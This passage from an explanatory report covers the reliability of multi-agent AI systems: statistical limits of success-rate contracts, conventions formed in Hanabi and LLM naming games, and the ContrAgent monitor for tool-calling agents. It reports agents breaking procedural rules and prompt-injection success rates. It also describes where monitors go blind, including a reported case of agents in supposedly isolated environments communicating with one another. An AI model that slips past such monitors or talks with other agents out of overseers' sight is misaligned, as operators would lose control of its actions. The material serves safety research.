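A new test of 128 episodes would almost certainly reveal the drift from 0.97 to 0.80, because the expected number of failures rises from about 4 to 26. Smaller changes are harder to detect. An agent that has dropped to 0.95 would still score at least 97% in about one test in nine, and an agent at exactly 0.97 would score below 97% in more than half of tests.

Klukas and Neary's cycle measures success only until training ends, so an operator whose agents keep learning in use would have to keep measuring it. If the operator re-tests every 1,000 runs and the drift begins just after a test, the bounds allow an average of 260 failed runs before the next test, compared with 90 without drift.

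Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of the whole, but with contracts, engineers need to re-test only the component that changed. This works only if the change is confined to that component, which is not always the case.

### An average is not a guarantee

A success rate from 128 episodes is an estimate, so Vin and colleagues use a standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to convert test results into a lower bound with a stated confidence. For example, 124 successes in 128 episodes, or 97%, give a lower bound of about 93% with 95% confidence. Three such results give a joint bound of 79%, compared with 91% if the raw success rates are used. If the tests are independent, their confidences multiply, so the joint bound has a confidence of only 86%.

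More episodes would narrow that gap, but the measured rate would still be an average rather than a worst case. Klukas and Neary's contracts require the agent to succeed with the stated probability from every situation it may have to start from, while their tests average over a sample of those situations. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that the measured rates are not certified worst-case probabilities.

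Suppose the knight succeeds 99% of the time from nine of its ten starting cells and 79% of the time from the tenth. Its average over the ten cells is 97%, so it appears to meet a requirement of 0.97. If the previous agent's behavior then drifts so that the knight always starts in the tenth cell, the knight's success rate falls to 79%, although its policy hasn't changed. A retest that samples all ten cells equally would still show 97%.

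A team of agents can still fail even when its stated probability of success is correct. If the team succeeds in 91% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of completing 50 runs without a failure is below 1%. Without a shield, the agents also fail while they learn, which is acceptable in a simulated maze but not on a road.

Assigning blame also becomes a statistical problem. Under RSS, investigators can ask after a single crash who departed from the proper response. A contract with a required probability of 0.97 allows failures in 3% of runs, so one failure doesn't show that an agent broke it. Investigators need a long record of runs to tell whether the agent's success rate has fallen below 0.97 or the agent was just unlucky.

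## Language-model agents: conventions they form and contracts that monitor them

Every contract described so far has an author, but agents that learn together also come to rely on regularities in each other's behaviour that nobody specified. Researchers have measured this dependence with the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which agents did very well with partners who shared their conventions but very badly with others.

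### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one in each colour, by playing cards in the right order, for at most 25 points. Three cards played out of order end the game. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Because each hint uses a turn, experienced partners give hints extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

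Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents by self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself. The agents differed only in their random seed and neural network design. On average, an agent scored 23.97 points with its own training partner and 2.52 with the other agents. As at Überlingen, each convention worked well among those who shared it. In one mismatch, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood "play your second card".

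A simpler game shows the cause. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play leads each agent to one of the nine, but two separately trained agents pick the same one only a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one they can both single out without an agreement.

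Hu and colleagues propose a training method called other-play, which leads agents to such choices. Self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected team score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, φ can rearrange the five colours in 120 ways. An agent then can't learn that a red hint means "discard", because its partner may see the same hint as blue.

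The table gives average scores. "Card prediction" is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether a card is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | With own training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

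Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Some private conventions survive other-play. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are rearranged. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents to do without conventions. It reports that in three-player Hanabi these agents scored 20.52 points with their own partners and 20.41 with separately trained ones, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for other-play agents. Conventions therefore raised scores by about 3.5 points among agents that shared them and lowered scores by about 3 points among agents that did not.

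### A naming game for language models

Hanabi agents acquire their conventions over a long period of training. Language models can form conventions while they are in use, because their prompts can include a record of earlier interactions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, tested this with a naming game:

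1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
2. Each agent receives a list of ten letters in random order, along with a record of its last five interactions. It chooses one letter.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.

The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a wider population, but populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter. A population of 200 Llama 3 agents did too.

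When the list contained only Q and M, an agent with no memory chose each about equally often, but populations of agents usually settled on M. All 40 populations of Llama 3 did so, as did all 40 of Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 for Llama 2 and 26 of 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This bias comes from how agents react to mixed experience. After a Llama 3.1 agent fails twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it plays M next in 85% of cases. After the same two failures in the opposite order, it plays Q next in only 45% of cases. Testing agents one at a time, before they have any history, would not reveal this. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that interaction can override a model's individual preferences, and that this effect changes with group size in ways that differ between models.

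### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that had long agreed on one letter and made some of the agents always use the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents were needed to make the rest switch.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
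| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 population abandoned Q without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The figures for language models come from ten runs each, or three for Llama 3. For most of the models, the population had to switch within 30 rounds, so smaller committed groups might succeed with more time.

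A designer can't assume that a convention is secure as long as, say, fewer than a fifth of the agents are faulty or hostile. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold depends on the model, the size of the group, and which two conventions are competing. They also found that a convention that resists one rival may still be vulnerable to another.

### Objections and a 2026 replication

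Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just be reproducing descriptions of such experiments from their training data. They gave 14 models the rules and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, though fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. They also argue that agreement is trivial because the simulation makes agents keep the last word that matched.

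In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that from each model's perspective, the game involved only one partner. If every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. A memorised ending also wouldn't explain why committed minorities can overturn an established convention.

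For safety, the origin of a convention matters less than whether other agents rely on it, but it does affect how well the results generalize to situations not covered in the models' training data.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) repeated the naming game with 12 smaller models, again using 24 agents and ten names. Ten of the models formed conventions, and Bin Tareaf also tested committed minorities of up to 40% in nine of them. A minority of 20% was enough for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. No tested minority succeeded in the other two.

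Five models had agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf reran the game with a different order for each agent. The agents still agreed, but only after 75 to 129 interactions. They also still favoured the same name, so a preference they already shared partly explains the agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.

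The conventions could also be fragile. When Bin Tareaf changed the layout of the agents' character descriptions from sentences to a table, the share of runs in which the model Phi-3 formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how the most capable models behave.

### From names to safety rules

In the naming game, all the names are equally good and an agent gains only by matching the others. Some safety rules are like this, such as which robot goes first at a doorway or what a status label means. With other rules, an agent may have reasons to comply or not that don't depend on matching the others, and the naming game doesn't test these. For example, an agent may gain by issuing refunds without approval even if all the others ask for approval, and its training may give it reason to ask even if none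 of the others do.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closer by using opinions on which models have leanings of their own. They told each agent which of two opinions the other agents held and asked for its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

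P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here m is the first opinion's lead in the group, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion.

Suppose that 45 of 50 agents hold the second opinion, so m = −0.8, and that β = 2. If the model leans slightly towards the first opinion, with h = 0.1, an agent chooses that opinion with probability 6%. This is less than the 10% of agents who hold it, so support shrinks further. If h = 0.5, the probability is 23%, so the group moves towards the first opinion.

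For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could stay stuck on the opinion it would not have chosen if it had started evenly split. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, however, the group always returned to renewable energy. A strong enough leaning can therefore protect a rule from a bad majority, but a weak one may not. The agents only stated opinions, so the experiment did not test whether they would also follow a majority in breaking a rule they had been told to keep.

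### ContrAgent and its three verdicts

A designer who doesn't want to depend on conventions can write the important ones as contracts and monitor them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that does this for language-model agents that act through tool calls. A tool call is a request to other software, for example to send an email or issue a refund.

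1. A language model translates a policy document into contracts in temporal logic, and people review the result.
2. For each contract, ContrAgent sets up one checker for the assumption and another for the guarantee.
3. When the agent proposes a tool call, ContrAgent tests simple facts about it, such as which tool it uses, the amount of money and how many calls came before. It then updates the checkers.
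4. If the call would break a guarantee beyond repair, ContrAgent blocks it and tells the agent why.

No language model takes part in the checking, so the same record always produces the same verdict.

In the main example, a contract requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. The agent obtains the approval and then proposes a $50 refund. No later action could make that refund comply, so ContrAgent blocks it before any money moves.

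At every step, each contract has one of three verdicts:

- FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair, while the assumption has not failed.
- IDLE means that the assumption has failed beyond repair, so the contract no longer requires anything of the agent.
- ACTIVE means that neither has happened. The agent may still have duties to complete.

ContrAgent assigns fault to the agent if any contract is at FAIL, and to the environment if any contract is at IDLE. The environment includes users, tools and other agents, so when one agent in a team breaks a guarantee, this can cause another agent's assumption to fail.

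The contract in the refund example assumes nothing about the environment, so only the agent can be at fault. Suppose it instead assumes that the policy service always returns valid authorisation data. The table shows the verdicts in four sessions without blocking.

| What happens | Final verdict | At fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obtains approval and refunds $40 | ACTIVE | Nobody |
| The agent obtains approval and refunds $50 | FAIL | Agent |
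| The service returns invalid data, then the agent refunds $50 | IDLE | Environment |
| The agent refunds $50, then the service returns invalid data | IDLE | Environment |

The third session satisfies the contract vacuously, because the assumption failed and a refund of any size would therefore comply. In live use, ContrAgent can reduce this problem by withholding the invalid data from the agent, but it can't undo anything the service has already done.

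The fourth session is more troubling because the service was still working properly when the agent broke the limit. A live monitor would have returned FAIL and blocked the refund, but a replay of the finished session returns IDLE because it first checks whether the assumption held throughout. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo prove that live and replayed verdicts agree for safety guarantees, but only if the assumption holds to the end. The agent would be at fault under Abadi and Lamport's contract with time steps, because the assumption had held at every step before the breach.

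A liveness guarantee, such as "the agent eventually confirms every refund", remains undecided until the session ends. ContrAgent therefore keeps the contract at ACTIVE, reminds the agent of its unfinished duties when the session ends, and gives the verdict FAIL if the agent still doesn't complete them.

### Experiments, costs and limits

The main live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures that permit some tasks and forbid others. The table shows averages over seven areas, such as banking and healthcare, for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

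| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The other safeguards prevented most forbidden tasks, but they also stopped many permitted ones. With a weaker version of Gemini, rules in the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent, 68% instead of 90%.

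The contracts did less well on recorded sessions from 23 models, where they caught about 75% of the unsafe ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 98%, which also counts forbidden tasks that the agent itself declined. To check whether ContrAgent had misread the records, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo gave it perfect information about whether the key action had succeeded. Detection rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so they conclude that the missed cases came from gaps in what the contracts cover.

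A second test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. In recorded attacks on 22 models, the contracts would have reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts relied on a list of legitimate recipients and actions, which came from the benchmark's description of each task. A company would have to write such a list itself. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call, for example because they only changed the agent's written answer.

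On τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, ContrAgent measured how often agents reached the right result without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but every one of those tasks had a breach in at least one attempt. The main reason was that Claude broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn in nearly every successful session. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rises to between 19% and 59%. A count of breaches is therefore a poor measure of danger unless the rules are weighted by how much harm a breach could do.

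The checks typically take less than a millisecond per call. Writing and reviewing the contracts takes people's time, and Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo have not shown that a language model can do this reliably alone. Two of the three work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

ContrAgent also can't evaluate the meaning of free text, and it relies on the surrounding software to report every event. If agents communicate through a channel the software doesn't report, a contract that assumes they are isolated can fail without changing the verdict. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated environments had communicated with one another, as summarised in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

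### Drift that breaks no written term

A monitor can stop some kinds of drift. If an agent starts giving larger refunds, because of an update or for any other reason, ContrAgent will block the first one above $42. But it can't block departures from a convention that nobody wrote down.

Suppose one agent checks refund requests and another pays them. The checking agent marks each request with Q or M, and the paying agent has learned that Q means "checked for fraud". The written contract requires only an approval and a limit of $42. After an update, the checking agent starts putting Q on every request it has opened. The paying agent approves and pays fraudulent claims of $40, and the contract's verdict stays ACTIVE because these payments meet both requirements. The paying agent was relying on behaviour that nobody had promised, like drivers who had come to expect a robotaxi to yield.

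Once the operator knows about the convention, they can add a guarantee that requires the checking agent to run the fraud check before it marks a request with Q, and the monitor will catch the next breach. Finding the convention is harder, because the agents may never have stated it and a change as small as a new prompt layout may end it.

An operator could instead watch for misunderstandings between agents, but these may be brief. In one of Bin Tareaf's runs, six committed agents in a population of 24 replaced an established name within 162 interactions. Mismatches occur during such a change but stop once everyone has adopted the new name, and an agent outside the group that still relies on the old name gets no warning.

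An operator could run a more direct test, based on the Hanabi experiments, by pairing each updated agent with saved copies of earlier agents on a set of practice tasks. A sharp fall in the score, like the fall from 24 points to 2.5 with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, would show that the agents no longer share a convention they need. The test wouldn't identify the convention, and it would miss any that the practice tasks don't require.
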